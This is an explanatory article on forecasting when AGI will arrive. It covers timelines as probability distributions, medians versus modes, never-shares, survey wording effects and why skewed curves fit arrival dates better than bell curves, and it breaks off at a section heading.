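# Forecasting when AGI will arrive: personal estimates as bell curves and skewed distributions

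## Arrival dates as probability distributions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive work. For years, company heads, researchers and professional forecasters have predicted when it will arrive, and most of them name a single year. Hardly anyone who says "AGI in 2032" rules out 2031 or 2033. That person might give some probability to next year, more to the years around 2030, a little to the 2050s, and perhaps a little to AGI never arriving. Forecasters call one person's probability distribution over the date of a stated AI milestone a timeline, and two people who name the same year can have very different timelines.

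### Probabilities that belong to a person

The probabilities in an AGI timeline are personal, meaning they measure how strongly a particular person believes that AGI will arrive by a given date. They can't be found by counting repeated trials, as with a roulette wheel, because AGI will arrive only once or not at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the classic definition, from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, in terms of bets. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if AGI arrives by the end of 2030. If someone would be equally willing to buy or sell it for 30 cents, their probability that AGI arrives by then is 30%.

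The same definition gives a reason why personal probabilities should add up. Suppose someone gives 30% to arrival by the end of 2030 and 25% to arrival in 2031–2035, but only 45% to arrival by the end of 2035. A trader can sell this person tickets on the first two for a total of 55 cents and buy a ticket on the third from them for 45 cents. Whatever happens, the payouts cancel and the trader keeps 10 cents. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book, and the usual argument is that a rational person's probabilities should not expose them to one.

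The betting definition has problems, some of which matter for AGI. A person may refuse to bet, or may find any price between 20 and 40 cents acceptable, which makes their probability a range. The event may also change what the winnings are worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a man in Britain who, during the solar eclipse of August 1999, placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. One fix is to ask only what price the person considers fair, whether or not they would place the bet.

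### One timeline, drawn three ways

The table below shows a hypothetical person's AGI timeline as of the start of 2027. The hazard rate in the last column is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived earlier. For periods longer than a year, the table gives the yearly average.

| Date of arrival | Probability | Total by end of period | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5% | 5.0% |
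| 2028 | 9% | 14% | 9.5% |
| 2029 | 12% | 26% | 14.0% |
| 2030 | 10% | 36% | 13.5% |
| 2031 | 8% | 44% | 12.5% |
| 2032 | 7% | 51% | 12.5% |
| 2033 | 6% | 57% | 12.2% |
| 2034 | 5% | 62% | 11.6% |
| 2035 | 4% | 66% | 10.5% |
| 2036 | 3% | 69% | 8.8% |
| 2037–2041 | 11% | 80% | 8.4% |
| 2042–2051 | 10% | 90% | 6.7% |
| 2052–2071 | 5% | 95% | 3.4% |
| Never | 5% | | |

Plotting the second column gives a density curve, whose height shows how likely each date is relative to the others. The curve spreads the probability for each longer period evenly over its years, so the 11% for 2037–2041 becomes 2.2% a year. Otherwise, that period would look almost as likely as 2029. Each character along the bottom of the plot represents one year, and each dot marks a year with a probability of 0.25%.

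```
 12% |  #
 10% |  ##
  8% | ####
  6% | ######
  4% |#########
  2% |###############
  1% |#########################....................
      2027      2037      2047      2057      2067
```

The third column gives a cumulative curve, which shows the probability that AGI has arrived by each date. It can only rise or stay level. This one stops at 95% because the forecaster gives a 5% chance that AGI never arrives.

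```
100% |
 90% |                        #####################
 75% |            #################################
 50% |     ########################################
 25% |  ###########################################
 10% | ############################################
      2027      2037      2047      2057      2067
```

The left edge of each row in the second plot marks a percentile, the date by which a given share of the probability has accumulated. The 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile, in 2028, to the 90th, at the end of 2051. The quartiles (the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles) fall in 2029, 2032 and 2039. The 50th percentile is also the median, so this person could fairly say "AGI in 2032" while still giving a 10% chance that it arrives after 2051 or never.

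Forecasters publish both kinds of reading. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists an older forecast of transformative AI that took its cues from the computation nature needed to produce intelligence. Read by year, the forecast gives 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Read by percentile, it gives 2031 for the 10th, 2052 for the median and some date after 2100 for the 90th. These are the same curve, read upwards from the dates in one case and across from the probabilities in the other. (Which of the two questions an interviewer puts to a person does affect the answer.)

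The mode is the single most likely date, where the density curve peaks. For the invented forecaster it is 2029, but this is a poor guide to when AGI will probably be here. The forecaster gives only a 12% chance that AGI arrives in 2029, and a 74% chance that it still hasn't arrived by the end of that year.

A falling density doesn't necessarily mean that the forecaster expects progress to slow. Between 2029 and 2033 the density halves, from 12% to 6%, but the hazard rate only falls from 14.0% to 12.2%. Most of the fall in density occurs because the forecaster has already assigned 51% to dates before 2033, so the 6% for that year comes out of the remaining 49%.

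### Skew, and the chance of never

On a bell curve (a normal distribution), the two sides mirror each other, and the mode, median and mean all fall on the same date. The invented timeline is right-skewed, meaning its tail is longer towards late dates than towards early ones. Its 80% interval runs from about four years before the median to about nineteen years after it. Half of the probability has to fit into the few years before the median, while the other half can spread over many later years.

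Skew also separates the mean, median and mode. The mean is the sum of each date multiplied by its probability. Excluding the "never" row and rescaling the rest to 100% gives a mean of 2035, three years after the median and six after the mode. A few very late dates account for much of these gaps. Moving the 5% for 2052–2071 a century later would shift the mean to 2040 without changing the median.

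The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, is a convenient model for this shape. It makes a wait of less than half the median as likely as a wait of more than twice the median. The invented quartiles come close to this pattern, since they fall about three, six and thirteen years after the start of 2027.

Real timelines can be far more lopsided. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, gave his to Robert Wiblin in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded that July. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from about three years after the interview to more than a hundred years after it. The interval therefore starts about nine years before the median and ends at least 88 years after it.

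The 5% for never is an example of a never share, the probability a person gives to the milestone not being reached at all or, where a survey stops at some year, not within the period asked about. A person might give some probability to never because a catastrophe could come first, or because governments might ban the technology for good. Any never share above zero, even 0.1%, leaves the mean undefined, because "never" has no date to multiply by its probability. If one treats never as a date infinitely far away, the mean is infinite. The 2035 figure above is therefore a conditional mean, the average over only those cases in which AGI arrives.

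The median is more robust, but it exists only if the never share is below 50%, so that the cumulative curve reaches 50% at some date. It also moves later as the never share grows. If the invented forecaster raised the never share from 5% to 20% and reduced everything else in proportion, the median would move from 2032 to 2034; at 40% it would be 2041. Other percentiles have their own limits. A 90th percentile exists only if the never share is below 10%, so for someone who gives never 15%, the 80% interval from the 10th to the 90th percentile has a start date but no end date.

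### What a "two-year timeline" means

In conversation, people reduce the whole distribution to remarks like "I have a two-year timeline". Koby Lewis (2026), in *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, asked which feature of the distribution the two years refer to. Lewis first thought of the mean, but it doesn't work if the speaker allows any chance that AGI never arrives. The remaining options were the median and the conditional mean, which assumes that AGI does arrive. Lewis guesses that most people intend the median, because it is the measure mostly used by sources that state one, such as the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, Epoch AI, and ESPAI, a large survey of AI researchers. Some speakers may have no particular measure in mind. A reader of the note commented that they usually think of the mode, which tends to make timelines sound shorter.

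Under the invented distribution, the same beliefs at the start of 2027 give a timeline of two years by the mode, five by the median and eight by the conditional mean. A listener who takes "two years" to mean an even chance of arrival by then is badly misled, because the forecaster puts that chance at only 14%. Lewis recommends saying which measure the number is, and mentioning the probability that AGI never arrives if it is large enough to matter. Giving two percentiles alongside the median would help more, because they also show how wide the distribution is. In his interview with Wiblin, Ord says that a common mistake about timelines is to take in the point estimate and ignore the error bars.

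### Which milestone the date belongs to

Another mistake on Ord's list is using the same words to forecast very different things. By some accounts, AGI is already here. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man offered a definition or a test.

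Careful forecasters get very different curves for different milestones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, distinguishes a Superhuman AI Researcher from Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The first is, roughly, AI so good at research that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The second is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all judged in November 2026 that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Their probabilities that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028 were between 35% and 65%.

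Ord's 2038 is for a different milestone, transformative AI, which he defines as systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that have at least doubled the pace of scientific and technological progress. The eleven years between 2027 and 2038 are therefore a poor measure of how far he and the AI Futures Project disagree. Part of the gap is a real difference of opinion (and his interview predates their November evidence), and part comes from the difference in milestones.

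Ord thinks "AGI" is a useful term even though it is vague. He compares it to a cloud around a mountain, with superintelligence as the clear air above. Hikers far below can see the cloud plainly and pack ropes for the stretch with poor visibility. As they climb, the haze thickens so gradually that they cannot say at which step they entered the cloud, but hours later they all agree that they are above it. Similarly, both terms are most useful when what they describe is still far off. Ord concedes that it is already debatable whether today's AI is AGI. He forecasts the arrival of transformative AI instead of AGI, because he thinks that threshold matters most to people planning their strategies and careers.

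Several readers replied that his substitute is just as vague. He had given three examples of the threshold he had in mind: AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. One reader objected that these differ a good deal from one another and that each is itself vague. It is unclear how anyone would establish that AI "could" take over, or distinguish the permanently unemployable from the unemployed. People may argue for years afterward about whether AI has crossed such thresholds, just as they now argue about AGI. Another reader thought the three could plausibly come years apart, and would want a separate distribution for each.

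Ord conceded the vagueness but defended the choice. He wants to know when the work of making AI safe must be finished, and he knows of no precise, checkable milestone that tracks this deadline. If he used a measurable one, such as AI being able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs, he would then have to forecast how its date relates to the deadline. That date would also depend on the last 1% of jobs, some of which people may reserve for humans because of legal responsibility or personal attachment.

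His answer seems right for planning, but it doesn't help with scoring forecasts, because nobody can mark a forecast right or wrong if the parties can't agree on whether the event has happened. A vague milestone also limits how narrow an honest timeline can be. Someone who would be unsure, even looking back, whether the threshold was crossed in 2029 or 2033 should not give a two-year interval.

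## How people state a personal estimate

The invented forecaster had a probability for every row of the table. Most people start with far less, such as a sense that AGI is about ten years away but might come much sooner. To turn this into a curve, they have to choose a milestone, put numbers on a few dates, fill in the rest and check the result. The choices they make at each step can shift the estimate by years.

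### From a hunch to a curve

A forecast needs to define its milestone and list its conditions. Scott Alexander, a blogger who worked on AI 2027 (a step-by-step story of how AI might develop, published in April 2025), posted his own timeline in June 2026. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and he assumes no catastrophe such as a nuclear war and no international pause on AI research. Ruling out a pause is a large assumption, since he also sees about a 40% chance that the US and China will agree on a good one while humans can still stop AI. Some of those pauses would come after AGI, but any that came earlier would delay it, so his timeline would be later without this assumption.

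When everyone uses the same measurable milestone, differences between their dates mostly reflect real disagreement. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen in 2030 or earlier. The median date was 2028 among superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, and 2037 among the public.

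The next step is to fix a few points on the cumulative curve. A person can name dates for given probabilities or probabilities for given dates. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts by what year they would see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of what the paper called high-level machine intelligence. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000 or tick a box labelled "never", which gives a rough idea of a person's never share. Someone who names a year for 50% but ticks "never" for 90% has a never share between 10% and 50%, because their curve levels off somewhere between those two probabilities.

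Three points leave most of the curve unspecified. The simplest way to fill in the rest is to join the points with straight lines on the cumulative plot, which spreads the probability evenly over the years between them. Survey researchers usually fit a formula instead. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's three points from the 2023 round of ESPAI, the survey of AI researchers. A gamma distribution is a right-skewed curve defined by two numbers.

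Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the survey answers and found that a gamma curve can match two of a person's points but usually misses the third. In one bad case, the respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. A gamma curve also climbs to 100%, which leaves no room for the possibility that AGI never arrives. These errors hardly changed the survey's overall results, because most of the fits were acceptable, but they would matter a lot to someone who wanted an accurate picture of their own beliefs. The respondents never saw their fitted curves, but anyone building a personal timeline can look at the curve and check whether they believe the probabilities it gives beyond the points they supplied.

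The tails need the most checking, because points near the middle barely constrain them. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes how two forecasters adjusted the output of their own computer model by hand in December 2025. Eli Lifland moved his median for the full automation of coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He also moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Daniel Kokotajlo kept his median but widened both ends, giving about a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and about a 6% chance of there still being no AGI in 2050. Whatever method produced their curve, anyone can check its tails by asking how likely a very early or a very late arrival is.

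### Buckets, scribbles and stages

In 2020, users of the forum LessWrong posted AGI timelines drawn with Elicit, an online tool that turned probabilities for ranges of dates into a curve. Several divided the future into a few broad scenarios and gave each a probability. One participant gave 20% to current work leading directly to AGI within 15 years, 55% to major bottlenecks delaying it to 2035–2070, and 10% to the rest of the century. The remaining 15%, beyond 2100, covered scenarios in which humanity deliberately holds off or a catastrophe stops AI research.

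That was the participant's second attempt. The first gave a 30% chance to humanity holding off, but another user persuaded them that this was far too optimistic. It also put some probability in 2080–2100 that belonged after 2100. Such mistakes are easier to spot on a drawn curve than in a list of percentiles, but the tool handled "never" less well. One participant thought that if quantum computers hadn't produced AGI by about 2037, nothing would. On a friend's advice, they put the leftover probability after 2100, where it looks the same as a forecast of AGI in the twenty-second century.

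In *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*, the blogger dynomight drew possible futures instead of probabilities. Dynomight started with a graph from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which shows how long humans take to do the software tasks that successive models can complete. Dynomight used a version that requires an 80% success rate, drew 50 lines by hand to continue the trend, and counted how many had reached a given task length by each year. The AI 2027 team had suggested that AI able to do its own research would need to handle tasks that take humans between one month and ten years.

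| Task length | Lines that reach it by 2050 | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 47 of 50 | 2028.7 | 2032.3 | 2039.3 |
| 1 year | 44 of 50 | 2029.5 | 2034.8 | 2041.4 |
| 10 years | 27 of 50 | 2029.2 | 2037.7 | 2045.0 |

The percentiles in the bottom row must cover only the lines that reach ten-year tasks by 2050. Only 27 of the 50 lines do, so 2045 can't be the date by which 90% of all the lines have reached them. Counting all 50, the median for ten-year tasks falls in the late 2040s, about a decade later than the table shows.

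Dynomight defends the method by arguing that formal models also depend on made-up numbers, which the mathematics makes harder to see. Simulations are useful when a system follows well-understood rules with complicated consequences, as the climate does. Dynomight thinks the time-horizon forecast behind AI 2027 mostly extends a single line on a graph. One commenter on *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027* had expected the post to conclude that drawing random lines was the same nonsense as simplistic modelling. The AI Futures Project sees more value in models because it is hard to combine many considerations without one. It also guesses that trend extrapolation has a better record than intuition alone. Scribbling does make a person's assumptions visible, but all 50 lines leave out whatever that person has overlooked. They also can't represent a chance smaller than 2%, so they show the tails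 only crudely.

Another approach is to split the path to a milestone into stages and add the waits. Alexander's median for AGI is 2034, and he gives a median of four more years until AI clearly outdoes the greatest human minds in nine fields out of ten. Adding the two gives 2038, but the median of a total generally isn't the sum of the medians. Suppose two independent stages each take one, two or ten years with equal probability. Each has a median of two years, but the median for both together is eleven, because at least one stage takes ten years in five of the nine combinations. If the stages were always fast or slow together, the median total would be four years. Real stages probably fall between these extremes. Alexander, for example, thinks compute shortages could delay AGI and also slow what comes after it. A safer method is to draw a duration for each stage at random, add them, repeat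 this thousands of times and read the percentiles off the totals.

An estimate can also combine curves for alternative routes to AGI. One LessWrong participant drew one curve for AGI built with existing methods and another for all other AGI, then blended the two. The participant gave the first curve a weight of 1/4, calculated by multiplying the chances that three steps of development would each work (3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2).

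### How wording changes the answer

"By what year is there a 50% chance?" and "What is the chance by 2040?" are questions about the same curve, so a consistent person's answers should agree. The 2023 survey offers a large test of whether they do. That October, Grace and colleagues put questions to 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One milestone was high-level machine intelligence, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the respondents named the number of years until they would give it a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half gave its probability within 10, 20 and 40 years. Adamczewski lists the median answers before any curve-fitting:

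| Asked for years | Median answer | Asked for probabilities | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 5 years | Within 10 years | 10% |
| 50% chance | 20 years | Within 20 years | 30% |
| 90% chance | 50 years | Within 40 years | 50% |

People who named years gave a median answer that implied a 50% chance within 20 years, while people who named probabilities gave a median of only 30%. After Grace and colleagues fitted and averaged the curves, the wait until a 50% chance was 17 years for those who named years and 34 for those who named probabilities.

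*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, found the same effect in all its forecasting questions. It found no clear guidance on which wording produces more accurate forecasts, so it averaged the two. The effect also complicates comparisons between surveys over time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) follows 49 researchers who answered in both 2016 and 2019, and whose combined date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076. The change was statistically significant among people asked for probabilities (p = 0.03), but there was no sign of a change among people asked for years (p = 0.86).

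The description of the milestone had an even larger effect. Some respondents in 2023 answered a question about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than humans. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for all tasks, but not until 2116 for all occupations. Occupations are more or less made up of tasks, so the date for all occupations should be no later than the date for all tasks. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

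Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents gave later dates for occupations than for tasks. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a hard case may have led them to give later dates. Also, only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that some people may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have pictured companies adopting the machines, although respondents were instructed to consider only feasibility.

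The survey also provided a third, indirect estimate. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they joined it. Projecting that pace forward gave a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years for all tasks and far from the 93 for all occupations. This is modest support for the earlier date, since each answer covers only one area and the projection ignores any acceleration. People who learn about the survey second-hand may not know there is a later date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both.

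These answers are more than three years old, and AI has advanced a lot since then, so 2047 and 2116 are poor guides to when AGI will arrive. They are still good evidence that wording affects estimates. Someone whose median is 2040 can guard against this effect by asking themselves, some time later, how likely AGI is to arrive by 2040. If they answer 30% instead of 50%, they don't yet have a single curve, and averaging the two answers is more honest than keeping the first.

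### Alexander's three dates

Alexander gives a 25% chance of AGI, as he defines it, by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The quarter of the probability just before the median covers 7 years, compared with 11 years for the quarter just after it. In the table, "by" a given year is assumed to mean by the end of that year.

| Period | Probability | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 to end of 2027 | 25% | 16% |
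| 2028–2034 | 25% | 3.6% |
| 2035–2045 | 25% | 2.3% |
| After 2045, or never | 25% | |

He thinks AGI could come sooner if AI speeds up its own development, and later if progress meets some obstacle or computing power runs short. Much of the last quarter of his probability covers the possibility that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything". He mostly defers to the AI Futures Project and, within it, prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's earlier ones.

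For readers who find all this too probabilistic, he offers a "modal scenario" in which AGI arrives in 2031. The scenario makes more sense as a typical story chosen from the middle of his range. The year 2031 can't be the peak of a curve that rises steadily and then falls, because 2028, 2029 and 2030 would then each need at least the 16% a year that he gives to the period before them. That would total 48%, but he gives only 25% to the whole of 2028–2034. Drawing straight lines between his quartiles gives AGI about a 39% chance of arriving by the end of 2031. Someone who heard only "AGI in 2031" would not know that he gives it a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 25% chance of not arriving by the end of 2045.

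### What a single year leaves out

Toby Ord makes a similar point using Kokotajlo's timeline from early 2026. Kokotajlo led the work on AI 2027 and had a reputation for short timelines. His curve for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the later of the AI Futures Project's two milestones, peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some date after 2050. This implies at least a 10% chance that the milestone would not be reached by 2050, more than the 6% chance he had given in December of no AGI by 2050. The difference may be because the milestone for this curve was stricter.

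"Four years" is the correct median of Kokotajlo's curve, but Ord expects almost everyone to hear it as "between three and five years". He also thinks that people treat a named year as the point when they may start complaining that the prediction has failed. He suggests that a smart policymaker who understood the whole curve would take Kokotajlo to be saying that he has no idea when AGI will arrive, and that it could be next year or six presidential terms away. Ord admits that "no idea" understates the information in the curve, but considers it a much better summary than "four years".

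Ord also divides the curve by US presidential term. Kokotajlo's estimate implied a 28% chance of arrival during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later still. A government that planned only for arrival in the next term, the most likely one, would ignore 65% of the probability. It would be unprepared for early arrival and unable to take advantage of a long wait. The most likely period also depends on the unit of time, since the most likely single year, 2028, falls in the current term, but the next term has a higher total probability because it contains four full years close to the peak.

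Kokotajlo has since moved his median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026). His November forecasts with Lifland and colleagues are earlier still.

### Telling other people

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, advises governments to use AGI forecasts to build scenarios to prepare for, rather than as point estimates to optimise around. Officials can ask for a briefing on the whole curve, but a friend who asks when AGI is coming wants a one-sentence answer.

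One of Ord's readers told him that naming a single year seemed wrong for the reasons he had given, but that explaining a distribution to most friends would take an hour. The reader had tried saying that AGI's arrival "could well be between 2030 and 2040", which people seemed to find vague and unhelpful. Another reader proposed giving the three quartiles, as US colleges do for the test scores of admitted students, and adding the 5th and 95th percentiles for a fuller version. The first reader doubted that this would work, and guessed that more than 90% of people would find three numbers even more confusing than two.

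Neither of them had tested the idea on anyone. The comparison with test scores is weaker than it looks, because test scores describe many students who each have a known score, whereas a timeline describes one date that nobody knows. The complaint is convincing for words like "percentile", but less so if the speaker turns the numbers into ordinary odds. Alexander's quartiles become "one chance in four by the end of 2027, an even chance by 2034, and one chance in four that it takes until after 2045", which people can understand without knowing statistics.

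When there is room for only two numbers, the ends of the range are more useful than the median. For the researcher survey, Adamczewski pools the answers about tasks and occupations and suggests saying that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but will probably (80%) be feasible by 2103. His shorter version, "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103", loses too much, since a listener wouldn't guess that 40% of the probability lies outside those dates, half of it before 2048. Ord suggests saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. This keeps the early risk in view, but a number would be clearer than "can't rule out", which could mean anything from 1% to 30%.

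A written forecast can include all five numbers and the probability that AGI never arrives. Alexander gives three numbers, which leave a 25% chance that AGI arrives after 2045 or never. Readers can't tell whether he expects most of that probability to fall in the 2050s or thinks AGI may never come.

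## Why a symmetric bell curve fits arrival dates badly

To turn a few numbers like Alexander's into a full curve, a forecaster has to choose a shape for the rest. People often make that choice without noticing. "2032, give or take five years" describes a bell curve, or normal distribution, which needs only a centre *m* and a standard deviation *s*. Its density at date *t* is:

```
f(t) = e^(−(t − m)² / 2s²) / (s√(2π))
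```

A bell curve is symmetric because its formula squares the distance from the centre. About 68% of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the centre, and about 95% within two.

People summarize distributions with two numbers partly because two numbers are easy to remember and say, and partly out of habit. Limpert and Stahel (2011), in *Problems with Using the Normal Distribution*, point out that most scientific journals all but require authors to report data as a mean plus or minus a standard deviation, which brings a symmetric curve to mind. They usually found at least one paper per journal issue that described clearly skewed data this way.

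### A bell curve centred on 2032

Suppose "2032" means the start of 2032 and "five years" is the standard deviation. In early December 2026, the centre of the curve is just over five years away, so about 15.5% of the probability falls on dates that have already passed and only 0.13% falls after the start of 2047. The curve therefore makes an arrival in the past more than a hundred times as likely as a wait of more than twenty years. People who think AGI is already here wouldn't give its date as 2032.

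"Give or take" can also imply a narrower curve. If five years either side of the central date is an 80% interval, the standard deviation is 3.9 years and about 10% of the probability lies in the past. If it is a 95% interval, the figures are 2.6 years and 2%. Both readings put less probability in the past, but they worsen the shortage of probability on late dates. The chance of arrival after the start of 2042 falls from 2.3% to 0.5% with the 80% interval and to less than 0.01% with the 95% interval.

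Limpert and Stahel's "95% range check" tests whether a bell curve suits a quantity that can't be negative. The curve fails if the mean minus two standard deviations is below zero. In one of their examples, a study reported insulin concentrations in rats as 296 ± 172, and a bell curve with those values would give 4% of the animals negative insulin. A forecast that AGI is five years away, with a standard deviation of five years, also fails, because its range runs from −5 to 15 years. A forecast passes only if its standard deviation is no more than half the expected wait.

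One fix is to cut off the part of the curve that lies in the past and scale up the rest to total 100%. This removes the impossible dates, but it also moves the median from the start of 2032 to the end of that year, so AGI no longer has an even chance of arriving by the date the forecaster named. The probability that AGI arrives after the start of 2047 barely changes, rising from 0.13% to 0.16%.

Cutting also leaves the hazard rate as it was, because it multiplies the probability of every remaining date by the same factor. On a bell curve, the hazard rate never stops rising:

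| Year | Hazard rate |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 6% |
| 2032 | 16% |
| 2037 | 27% |
| 2042 | 39% |
| 2047 | 49% |

A rising hazard rate can be reasonable for a few years, and the invented forecaster's rose from 5% to 14%. But if AGI still had not arrived by the start of 2047, fifteen years after the date they named, the forecaster would have to give it about a 50% chance of arriving that year, when most people in that position would suspect they had misjudged the problem.

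The rising hazard rate also means that a cut bell curve's 75th percentile must be less than twice as far away as its median. The chance that AGI is still to come halves by the median and halves again by the 75th percentile, and the second halving takes less time than the first because the hazard rate is higher. This rules out a cut bell curve for both the invented forecaster, whose median and 75th percentile are about six and thirteen years away, and Alexander, whose were eight and a half and nineteen and a half years away when he posted them.

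### Curves for waiting times

A better approach is to forecast the wait from today with a curve that starts at zero. In the formulas below, *t* is the wait in years, *F(t)* is the probability that AGI arrives within *t* years, and *m* is the median wait. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a bell curve with centre 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Family | Formula |
|---|---|
| Exponential | F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt) |
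| Gamma | density f(t) = λ^k t^(k−1) e^(−λt) / Γ(k) |
| Lognormal | F(t) = Φ(ln(t/m) / s) |
| Log-logistic | F(t) = 1 / (1 + (m/t)^b) |
| Mixture of two curves | F(t) = w F₁(t) + (1 − w) F₂(t) |

The exponential curve has a constant hazard rate, λ, so the remaining wait has the same distribution however long the wait has already lasted. The gamma curve adds a shape number, *k*, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. When *k* is 1, the gamma curve is the same as the exponential curve. When *k* is above 1, the density rises to a peak before it falls, and the hazard rate climbs towards λ but never passes it.

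The lognormal curve has a hazard rate that rises and then falls. *Distributional Fitting and Tail Analysis of Lead-Time Compositions* (2026), a study of how far ahead Airbnb guests book, found that it also has a heavier tail than a gamma curve of similar centre and spread. Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, wrote on its website in 2025 that "AGI timelines are very lognormal". He expected the yearly probability of AGI to fall sharply after 2030, when companies could no longer keep increasing training compute so quickly. A lognormal curve's hazard rate may fall too gradually to match that view. With a median of 8 years and a 75th percentile of 16, it peaks at about 10% in the fifth and sixth years and is still 7% in the seventeenth. A sudden drop around 2030 would need a mixture of two curves, one for AGI this decade and another for AGI later.

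Under a log-logistic curve, each doubling of the wait multiplies the odds that AGI has arrived by the same number, 2^b. The curve's tail is heavier still, because at long waits each doubling divides the chance that AGI is still to come by only about that number.

A mixture is a weighted average of other curves, and *w* is the weight on the first. It can have two peaks, or a peak and a long plateau. Unlike the other families, it can also include a never share, the probability that AGI never arrives. To add a never share of 10%, the forecaster gives an ordinary curve a weight of 90% and assigns the remaining 10% to no date.

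### Four curves through the same two points

Suppose someone gives only two estimates, a median wait of 8 years and a 75th percentile of 16. Four of these families can match both exactly.

On a bell curve, the 75th percentile is 0.674 standard deviations above the centre. Here that gap is 8 years, so the standard deviation is 8/0.674, or 11.9 years. The exponential curve fits because the chance that AGI is still to come halves every 8 years. A gamma curve through these two points has *k* = 1, which makes it the same curve. For the lognormal, *s* is ln 2/0.674, or 1.03. For the log-logistic, the odds of arrival are 1 to 1 at 8 years and 3 to 1 at 16, so the odds triple each time the wait doubles. They reach 9 to 1, the 90th percentile, at 32 years.

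| | Normal | Exponential | Lognormal | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in the past | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10th percentile (years) | −7 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Median | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 75th percentile | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 90th percentile | 23 | 27 | 30 | 32 |
| 99th percentile | 36 | 53 | 87 | 145 |
| Chance of a wait over 50 years | 0.02% | 1.3% | 3.7% | 5.2% |

Counting from December 2026, the 99th percentile falls in 2062 on the normal curve and in 2172 on the log-logistic. Both curves are fitted to the same two judgements from the forecaster, so the 110-year difference comes entirely from the choice of curve family. The three skewed curves stay within about five years of each other up to the 90th percentile, but the waits until their 99th percentiles differ by a factor of nearly three. The fitted lognormal gives a 1% chance of arrival after 2114, but that date mostly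 reflects the shape of lognormals. Removing the part of the normal curve that lies in the past doesn't fix the problem either, since it moves the median from 8 years to nearly 12.

The same problem arises among symmetric curves. Gosling (2008), in *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions*, considered an expert whose median and quartiles matched those of a standard normal curve. He drew three curves through them, including a Cauchy curve, which looks like a bell but has very heavy tails. The Cauchy's 99th percentile is about 21 units above the centre, compared with 2.3 for the normal curve. Gosling then added the expert's 10th and 90th percentiles. People can often state probabilities only to the nearest five percentage points, and when he allowed for this imprecision, practically any symmetric curve with one peak still fitted.

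Gosling also recommends checking the fitted curve with the person whose beliefs it represents. He warns that the choice of tail can have serious consequences when there are no data to correct it, as is the case with AGI.

### What a third point adds

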